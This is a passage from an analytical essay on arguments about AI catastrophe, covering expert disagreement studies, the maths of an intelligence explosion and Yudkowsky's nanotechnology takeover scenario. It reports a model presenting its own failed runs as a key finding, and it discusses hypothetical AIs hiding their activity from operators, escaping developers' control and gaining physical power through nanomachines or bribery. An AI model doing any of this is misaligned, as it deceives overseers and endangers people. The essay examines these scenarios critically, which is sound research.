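The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't be used to estimate how common these views are. The forecasts are also old. In a related tournament in 2022, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. This counts against the sceptics' view of how slowly AI improves, but success in mathematics alone may not have changed their estimates of the risk of catastrophe much. In 2023 the median sceptic said that AI solving new mathematical problems would leave their estimate at 0.12%.

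### The premises of podcast guests

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted in December 2025) compares the arguments that people make about AI in public, without bringing opponents together. The researchers used language models to extract conclusions and premises from interviews on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, including premises that the guests left unstated. The models then sorted the premises into claims about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values.

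Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The models paired each pessimistic argument with each optimistic one by a different guest and searched for premises that couldn't both be true. When resolving one conflict would also resolve another, they counted only the first as a "root" disagreement.

Causal claims made up 29% of the premises but 40% of the root disagreements, and forecasts made up 11% of the premises but 26% of the root disagreements. Claims about present facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. Values made up 11% of the root disagreements. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how AI will develop and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually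 enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks that a world full of good AI systems could recover from failures. Yampolskiy expects systems to modify themselves and thinks an existential failure leaves no second chance.

Koçak and colleagues point out that this agrees with the adversarial collaboration, where the participants also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. The agreement is reassuring because the two studies used different methods. But podcast guests aren't typical members of the public, and the results depend on how well language models reconstruct what the speakers meant. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for a sample of 30 speakers.

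The method also cannot show why people reject a premise, which matters for Ricón's rule. It compares premises, so it will find that people disagree about premises. A guest who decided long ago that AI catastrophe was absurd, and now rejects whichever premise leads to it, would produce the same result as one who rejected the premise on its merits. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why people argue as they do. Field's survey has the same problem, because experts who think AI will remain a tool also tend to think the risks are overstated, and either belief could have led to the other.

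### Separating the premises from the conclusion

The adversarial collaboration comes closest to showing what happens when the conclusion changes, because the same people gave estimates for several outcomes. These are the medians, with the final estimates in the first row:

| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
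| A wider range of very bad outcomes from AI by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| The same range over the next thousand years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

The wider range includes extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. As the conclusion becomes less extreme, the ratio between the two groups' estimates falls from 167 to 1.3. The gap in percentage points, however, is larger in the second and third rows than in the first.

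The table doesn't show whether the sceptics object mainly to the extreme conclusion or to the premises behind it, because a weaker conclusion also needs fewer premises. AI could kill 60% of humanity without being able to reach every remote village, and it could do great harm within a thousand years even if it improves slowly. Sceptics who had no feelings about the conclusion and doubted only the premises about speed and the difficulty of killing everyone could produce the same table.

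The other studies don't separate the two explanations either, because none of them varied the premises and the conclusion independently. AI Impacts varied the premises but asked everyone about the same outcome. The passages that Field's experts read differed in premises, conclusion, style and author at once. The messages about jobs and extinction may also have differed in all these ways.

An experiment could vary the premises and the conclusion separately, using four versions of one argument. In two versions, AI gains physical power by building self-copying nanomachines. In the other two, it does so by bribing and blackmailing people, as one concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration suggested it might. One version in each pair concludes that AI could kill everyone, and the other that it could kill a million people. Respondents would rate the premises and the conclusion before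 reading the argument, then rate the conclusion again afterwards.

If far-fetched premises put people off, an argument that relies on bribery should persuade them more than one that relies on nanomachines, whatever the conclusion. If the extreme conclusion puts them off, an argument for the milder one should persuade them more, whatever the premises. Ricón's rule, on the audience reading, predicts more specifically that nanomachines should weaken an argument most when its conclusion is mild, because a listener may find nanomachines more plausible than human extinction but less plausible than an AI disaster that kills a million people.

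The experiment should also let people stop reading and record when they do. Ricón complained that listeners stop paying attention, and the existing studies tend to lose those people. Hou and colleagues excluded readers who failed a comprehension test, 24 of Field's 111 experts never reached the final part of the survey, and 40 people at the Harvard event answered only the first set of questions.

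## The argument for rapid takeoff

After two months of discussion, the sceptics and concerned researchers in the 2023 adversarial collaboration still disagreed about how quickly AI would go from matching people to far surpassing them. The argument for a very quick jump is decades old, and its original form is only a few sentences long.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

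Good's premises support the claim that the machine could design a better one, but they leave open how much better. If the first redesign raised intelligence by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and each later gain were half the one before, the machines would keep improving forever, but the total gain would level off at about 21%.

The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Chalmers uses "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as people, "AI+" for systems more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for systems as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is roughly:

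1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", which allows for wars, bans and lack of interest. To get from AI+ to AI++, he relies on the idea that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. A 10% gain then leads to another 10% gain, and the gains compound.

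But "soon" in this argument means within decades. Someone could accept every premise and still expect the progression from AI to AI++ to take fifty years. Chalmers treats an explosion in speed as a separate possibility. If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, an unlimited number of redesigns fit into four years.

An argument for rapid takeoff, which takes days to months, therefore needs more than Good or Chalmers provided. It could go as follows:

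1. *Automation:* developers will build AI that can do all the work of AI research at least as well as people.
2. *Feedback:* they will use it to improve AI, so that better AI means more and better research.
3. *Acceleration:* each gain in AI will speed up further gains by more than the growing obstacles slow them down.
4. *Persistence:* this will continue until AI is far superhuman.
5. *Speed:* the climb from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI will take only days to months.
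6. So there will be a rapid takeoff.

Most of the argument's extreme content is in the acceleration premise. Machines have taken over work from people many times, and have often helped to make better machines, without setting off an explosion. The speed premise comes close to restating the conclusion, so it needs support of its own. What a far superhuman AI could build, such as advanced nanotechnology, is a further question. A doubter could give a Moorean reply, rejecting the premises as a set because their conclusion is incredible, but the acceleration premise is specific enough to examine directly.

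### Whether anyone had supported the acceleration premise

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the premise needs much more support than its defenders have given it. The premise requires growth to keep accelerating through many rounds of improvement, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad thinks such an unusual pattern of growth calls for strong evidence, and that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom offered only short and fairly general arguments for it.

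Thorstad also gives reasons to expect the opposite. Good ideas get harder to find. Keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling at the usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part, and hardware eventually runs into physical limits. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in the ratings of chess programs.

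Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are built so that every 400-point difference multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Nobody knows which scale is right for general intelligence.

The example of chips is stronger but also inconclusive. Chip companies had to hire and train those extra researchers. If the researchers are AI systems, better software can enlarge the workforce by letting more of them run on the same chips. Acceleration would stop only if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the workforce. Thorstad's criticism of the older arguments is fair, since they gave no way of telling which would grow faster.

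### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Before anyone had much data on takeoff speed, people disagreed about what usually comes before a powerful technology. In the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued against a sudden jump. Christiano defined a "slow" takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would require growth of about 19% a year over those four years, several times the present rate.

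Christiano's main argument has two premises. The first is that slightly worse AI will exist before incredibly powerful AI does. The second is that this slightly worse AI would already transform the world almost as much. He concludes that incredibly powerful AI will arrive in a world that is already changing very fast.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that the first premise is often true in a way that doesn't matter, because a precursor can have nearly all of the technology and produce far less of the effect. Only about an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was a pile of uranium and graphite that almost could. The Wright brothers' earlier machines were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to wait and act only once it can hide everything.

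Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether the evolution of human intelligence is evidence for rapid takeoff. Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build power stations. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting for this ability, whereas engineers deliberately make AI more useful, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was dismissing the one known case in favour of an assumption that progress is smooth by default.

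Yudkowsky is right that Christiano's argument has a gap. The first premise is obvious if "slightly worse" means "slightly earlier", and the second is obvious if it means "slightly less useful", but on either reading the other premise is doubtful. However, the gap only shows that a sudden jump is possible. Yudkowsky described an AI that rebuilds itself inside a laboratory, gets ten times the computing power from its excited developers and then escapes their control, but he said explicitly that this was a counterexample and not a forecast.

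The argument for rapid takeoff has the same weakness. "AI will help to improve AI" is easy to believe, and in a weak sense computers have done this for decades, since engineers use them to design better chips. The argument needs the much stronger claim that this help will speed up progress more than the obstacles slow it down. Someone who wins agreement to the weak claim and then relies on the strong one makes the premise look more plausible than it is.

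### Measuring the returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave the acceleration premise a measurable form in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It depends on a number researchers call *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed, so that only software improves, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

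Both are among the authors of a more recent paper. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use this equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, E^λ / A^β.

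Chan and colleagues assume that once AI does all the research, doubling software quality (A) also doubles E, because developers can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and divides it by 2^β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from past progress in three areas of AI research, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and work out what would follow:

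- Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.
- Software efficiency now doubles roughly every 4.5 months. If the first doubling after full automation takes that long, the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6.
- The growth rate becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings, which take around 17 months.

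A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This would be an extraordinary acceleration, but 17 months is longer than the "days to months" of a rapid takeoff.

Most of the acceleration comes late. Under the same assumptions, the first nine doublings take 17 months and the next nine take less than seven weeks. The equation gives software of infinite quality by the nineteenth month, so it must stop being accurate before then. The jump from human-level to far superhuman AI could take a year and a half or a few weeks, depending on which of these doublings it spans, and nobody knows how many doublings separate the two.

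The result is also sensitive to r. The table keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, and changes only λ:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 53% | 9 months | 13-fold |
| 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 360-fold |
| 1.2 | 87% | 31 months | 90,000-fold |
| 1 | 100% | never | |
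| 0.7 | 123% | never (progress slows) | |

If r is 1.2, the low end of the central estimates, software would have to become about 90,000 times better before progress was ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, and that could easily happen before progress reaches that speed. So the persistence premise is hardest to satisfy when acceleration is mild.

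The evidence doesn't determine r precisely. The 90% credible intervals for the three areas run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values at which there is no acceleration. Chan and colleagues list further problems. The historical data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some gains credited to better software may have depended on that growth, which would make the estimates too high. Leaving out improvements made after a model's main training could make them too low. Ho and Whitfill's measure of research labour, a count of authors on published papers, is also rough.

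The average λ of 1.40 is surprising because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research, even though researchers often duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be just under 1 and there would be no explosion. If instead both estimates are too high but their ratio is right, a λ of 1 goes with a β of about 0.72, and progress still becomes ten times as fast after 23 months.

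The starting pace is another assumption. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to run the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers, once AI can do expert work at today's running costs. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) that its chips can generate each day by the 500,000 that a model uses for a day's research, and allow for a factor of ten in either direction. A frontier company employs thousands of researchers, and going from 5,000 to 20 million would multiply E by 4,000. With a λ of 1.40, the equation implies that research would become about 110,000 times as fast and software would double every two minutes.

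That is not credible, since a single large training run can take three months. The 17-month calculation avoids this problem by starting from today's pace, which assumes that replacing a few thousand people with millions of AI researchers makes no immediate difference. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. If full automation immediately made research five times as fast, the 17 months would shrink to between three and four, which would count as a rapid takeoff. The speed premise therefore depends on how much of its time the new workforce would lose waiting for other things.

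### Whether computing power holds research back

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether more thinking could make up for a shortage of chips. The answer depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In a bakery with one oven, extra bakers soon stop being useful, so σ is low.

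Suppose a company has 4,000 times as many researchers as before but the same number of chips, and that at the start the two inputs mattered equally. A standard economic formula then gives these increases in effective research:

| σ | Increase in effective research | Largest possible increase with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 63-fold | no limit |
| 2 | about 1,000-fold | no limit |

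Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, software alone can drive an explosion only if each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers would set one off even without AI. If σ is above 1, an explosion looks at least possible. A low σ still allows a one-off speed-up, as in the first row of the table, but the speed-up can't keep growing.

According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software doesn't solve this by itself, because it makes the experiments and the training runs cheaper by the same factor. The obstacle is much weaker if researchers can learn enough from small experiments, and they already predict some results for large models from very small ones. But some ideas work well only at large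 scale, and Chan and colleagues think the question is still open.

Tasks that AI can't do could also hold research back. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research capacity eventually grows at the slower of two rates: the growth of effective computing power, and the rate at which AI takes over tasks that only people could do before. Making existing AI cheaper is therefore not enough if people still have to do part of the work. With Ho and Whitfill's average figures, each doubling of the technology would have to raise research capacity by about 65% for progress to accelerate.

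Thomas Kwa and readers of a LessWrong post debated a similar limit while trying to infer research speed from how much code Anthropic's staff produce. Suppose coding takes half of a team's time, and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, the team could finish only twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. If it writes far more than that, either code can replace some of the other work or much of the extra code has little value. One reader's team now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

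### How much AI research AI now does

When Thorstad first made these criticisms, the automation premise was speculation about the future. It can now be checked inside the companies that build AI. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

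In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. But people had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and agents did very little high-level planning.

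In November, OpenAI published new figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Without human intervention, agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. In interviews, staff complained about the agents' research judgment. When asked about ideas behind a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights.

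All of this supports the automation premise, but doesn't show that it has come true. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested the premise by giving models its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, the best models met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees. These models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

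In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with six models. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Epoch's work includes graphic design and isn't the same as building frontier models, so the test is weak evidence of how fast AI research is going. It does show that AI can't yet take over a researcher's whole job, which the automation premise requires. Partial success can still require a lot of human checking. However, Epoch had already dropped one task, making simple charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

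Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that AI can do original work at the highest level. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to The Rundown AI, an internal model produced them, and the release included formal versions of many of the proofs, which a computer can check step by step.

These proofs also bear on the automation premise, because they refute the idea that AI can only recombine what people have already worked out. This makes it easier to believe that AI could come up with the ideas that AI research needs. But a mathematician can check a formal proof on a computer without running an experiment, while testing a new way to train a model may take weeks on thousands of chips. The proofs therefore provide little evidence about whether computing power is an obstacle. Even in mathematics, checking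 took work. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

### Whether research has sped up

A company can use a lot of AI without making faster progress. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures the value of the agents' work at list prices. OpenAI's own figures are consistent with monthly doubling, since the median researcher's use rose from a little over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October. This input roughly quadrupled in about two months, but nothing suggests that OpenAI's progress became four times as fast.

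The best evidence about progress itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks with access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

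The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. There was no control group, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

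METR's finding strongly supports the feedback premise. It is much weaker evidence of acceleration, because we would expect roughly a doubling of speed at this stage whether or not an explosion is coming. If computing power or human judgment is a firm limit, the speed-up in research from AI should level off at some modest factor. Without such a limit, it should pass through the same factor on its way to a larger one. The likelihood ratio between the two cases is therefore close to 1.

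Better evidence would come from watching what happens as models improve while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay the same. So far both have grown along with the models' abilities. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from AI have not reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. A company could test this directly by comparing teams that have the same AI agents but different amounts of computing power.

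OpenAI's September report contains weak, incidental evidence that σ is low. In August the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power used for one kind of training on those models fell by 59% in a week. Greater use on other models offset about 85% of the fall. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if chips are scarce. The evidence is weak because a company can be short of chips and still find ways to learn more from each experiment.

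### How credible each claim is now

The premise that AI speeds up AI research now deserves a credence well above 0.9. Anyone who denies it altogether has to explain away both METR's estimate and AI companies' own records of work that agents complete. One could reasonably dispute the size of the effect, and the companies have an interest in making it look large.

"Takeoff takes days to months" needs all five premises. Here are two sets of credences that seem compatible with the evidence, each conditional on the earlier premises and covering the next twenty years:

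| Premise | A cautious reader | A generous reader |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Feedback | 0.95 | 1 |
| Acceleration | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Persistence | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Speed | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| All five | 0.03 | 0.27 |

The cautious reader thinks chips, long training runs and tasks needing human judgment will probably keep the process slow. The generous reader thinks millions of AI researchers will find ways around most of these obstacles. Chan and colleagues suggest they might do so by learning more from small experiments and by improving the same model repeatedly instead of training a new one. Both readers could raise their totals slightly for other routes, such as a sudden discovery before AI can do all the research. For both, rapid takeoff is not established but not absurd either.

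The evidence of 2025 and 2026 should have raised most people's credence in rapid takeoff, but by less than a reader of the headlines might think. Suppose someone gave the automation premise a credence of 0.3 in 2022 and gives it 0.9 today, while their credence in the other four premises together, given automation, has stayed at 0.07. Their credence in rapid takeoff has tripled, from about 2% to about 6%. To raise it much further, they would need evidence about the obstacles to takeoff. The companies have published much more about how many tasks their agents complete than about how long chip shortages delay that work.

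## The argument from advanced nanotechnology

Even a very rapid takeoff would produce only software, running on chips and electricity that people supply. Anyone who argues that such software could kill everyone has to explain how it would gain power over the physical world. Yudkowsky's best-known explanation is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. In this scenario, an AI with internet access gets people who don't know what they are helping with to make simple molecular machines. These build better machines, which copy themselves, spread around the world unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment.

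Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model", not a forecast. It supports a more general claim, that a sufficiently intelligent system with some way to affect the world could easily gain overwhelming power "independent of human infrastructure". A superintelligence might do something nobody has thought of, but it could do at least this. Similarly, a beginner who sees a forced win in a chess position can be sure a grandmaster would win from there too, without knowing how.

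The beginner's reasoning depends on the win being real. If he has overlooked a defence, the grandmaster might still win, but the beginner has lost his reason for thinking so.

### Premise or illustration

The scenario can be a premise in an argument like this one:

1. A superintelligent AI could quickly build advanced nanotechnology.
2. With advanced nanotechnology, it could kill everyone and keep running without human industry.
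3. So a superintelligent AI could kill everyone and keep running without human industry.

Nanotechnology can also illustrate a weaker premise, that a superintelligent AI could find *some* way to do these things. Showing that nanotechnology is impossible would refute the first premise above but not this one. A doubter still needs a reason to believe that such a way exists, though, and a detailed example is one of the main reasons Yudkowsky offers.

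Readers of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critique of the scenario reposted on LessWrong, argued about how much it would matter if the example failed. One imagined Alice, who says ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. An expert shows that the boilers are fine, and Alice says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She could be right, but the reader thought people should now believe her prediction a little less. Another answered that the original theory was sabotage, and that exploding the boilers was only one thing a saboteur might do. A third reply was that if the ten clearest ways to sink the ship all turned out not to work, everyone would worry less about the saboteur, so ruling out one of them should also reduce the worry, but by less.

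Probability theory supports the third reply. Suppose a woman gives a credence of 0.5 to the claim that a superintelligence could gain this kind of power somehow. If it could, she thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the nanotechnology plan would work, and if it couldn't, the plan is bound to fail. When she learns that the plan wouldn't work, her credence in the general claim should fall to:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.29

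If she had given the plan only a 0.1 chance, her credence would fall to 0.47. So a believer can consistently say that the scenario's failure would change almost nothing only if they never thought it likely to work, in which case they shouldn't have called it a lower bound.

### Drexler and his critics

The scenario relies on Eric Drexler's ideas. According to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, a summary by an organisation that promotes the technology, Drexler proposed in 1981 that machines could build complex objects by positioning molecules with atomic precision. In 1986 he named such machines "assemblers" and predicted that they would bond atoms in "virtually any stable pattern". His book *Nanosystems* (1992) contains the detailed technical case. By 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix were emphasising the advantages of desktop factories over microscopic machines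 that copy themselves. Yudkowsky's scenario requires microscopic machines that can copy themselves and survive outdoors.

Living cells are the best evidence that something like this is possible. A bacterium is a molecular machine that can copy itself in 20 minutes, and human designs sometimes far outperform evolution's, as jets outperform birds. But a biologist who commented on *For FAI*, a 2013 LessWrong post about nanotechnology, pointed out that cells barely resemble Drexler's machines. They work in water, build nearly everything from a few dozen standard parts, and make so many small errors that all their machinery has to tolerate them. Cells show that molecules can form self-copying machines, but not that rigid factories could place atoms wherever a designer wanted.

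The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could not work. He reasoned that a machine would have to hold many atoms at once to control a chemical reaction. Its "fingers" would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. In an exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already assemble molecules precisely without them. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that machines that worked like enzymes could not make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon.

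*grey goo is unlikely*, a critique of self-copying nanobots, mentions the complaint that Smalley invented an unworkable design and then refuted it. The complaint is fair about Smalley's "fingers" objection, but the failure of one objection doesn't show that a design would work. Among other problems, the critique notes that a machine that needs a rare material can't easily copy itself in the wild, and that even algae and bacteria often run short of iron.

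The US Congress asked for an official opinion, and in the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), an expert committee reported that Drexler's arguments use accepted science but were hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in a laboratory. Scientists could model the necessary tools on a computer but could not build them, and a model showing that a structure would be stable doesn't show how to make it. The committee concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

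It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to studies of space elevators. Believers and doubters can both use this comparison, because a rocket put a satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator.

### An attempt to build with diamond

Ricón suggested that a concrete roadmap might make nanotechnology more credible to a newcomer. The Nanofactory Collaboration had one in the early 2000s. Its members planned to learn to build diamond a few atoms at a time and expected to be selling nanofactories by 2030.

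In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the computational physicist and blogger titotal (2023) investigated what happened to the project. Nearly all of its members worked on theory. In one study they simulated a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and let go. The better of two versions of the tool pulled the atoms off again in four tries out of five, a problem like Smalley's sticky fingers. A later paper reported that a better simulation worked every time, which titotal found surprising. Only one experimental team joined, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. After ten months it had a few blurry images of a diamond surface and switched to silicon, and the collaboration never placed a carbon atom on diamond.

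titotal guessed that, at the current rate of research, nanofactories of this kind were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Moriarty agreed that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. Enthusiasts also have a poor record of predicting when the technology will arrive. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky expected it by 2010 at the latest.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts the development of AI, replied that the speed of human research was beside the point. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory within a few years. In the discussion that followed, he and titotal gave roughly these estimates:

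| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying factory made of diamond-like material is physically possible | 80% | 0–10% |
| Some self-copying machine more impressive than existing life is physically possible | 95% | over 95% |
| A million cooperating superintelligences could build a powerful one within a few years | about 50% | probably not |

Kokotajlo and titotal nearly agreed on the second claim, although titotal had no idea *how* impressive such a machine could be. They mostly disagreed about how fast anyone could build it, and titotal thought that experiments would probably be the bottleneck. An AI that relied on people in laboratories would have to work at their pace, and people would need years to build it a fully automated laboratory. Kokotajlo thought people could work much faster under an AI's direction, and that an automated laboratory might take a year or two.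 But he was imagining AIs with "an obedient human nation" to serve them. An AI with that much help already has great power, so the case doesn't show how an AI without any would get it. Kokotajlo admitted that his 50% was a guess and said that titotal's figures were too.

*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* takes a middle position. It leaves open whether such machines are possible and argues only that nobody could invent them without repeated trial and error. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the AI has to succeed before anyone notices, because every failed experiment takes time and gives people another chance to find out.

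In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky answers an older version of this objection. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict the shapes of folded proteins. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did so with great accuracy, which should make anyone cautious about declaring a scientific problem too hard for AI. But AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had measured over several decades. Nobody has comparable data on building with diamond, so an AI would have to collect it or find a way to do without it.

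### Proteins that AI has designed

Proteins are a more promising starting point than diamond, because cells already use them to build things. Drexler expected the first generation of nanotechnology to use proteins, and AI has made clear progress in designing them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. The proteins were designed to bind to five chosen targets, and laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five. Specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

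This is impressive, since designing proteins used to require specialised models. It also makes it more believable that a future AI could design complicated molecular machinery. But a binding protein only has to stick to its target, while a self-copying machine also has to find raw materials, obtain energy, build all its own parts, assemble them correctly and pass on the instructions for doing so.

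The bacterial ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins, consists of about 55 different proteins and several RNA molecules, and it is only one part of the machinery a cell needs to copy itself. If an AI had to design 55 new proteins that work together, and each design had an independent 11% chance of working, the chance that all 55 would work on the first try would be less than one in 10⁵². If the AI could test each protein separately and replace the failures, it would need only about nine designs per protein, or 500 in total. Making the parts fit together would take many more tests.

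The results therefore support the general idea of AI-designed molecular machines more than they support Yudkowsky's scenario. They show that AI can propose good candidates, but that a laboratory still has to test which ones work. An 11% success rate is very useful to a drug company that can tolerate eight failures in nine attempts, but an AI with only one chance would need a much higher rate.

### Vivid details

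People often judge a story more probable when it contains more detail, although every added detail is another thing that could be false. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then asked 142 students which was more probable:

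- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

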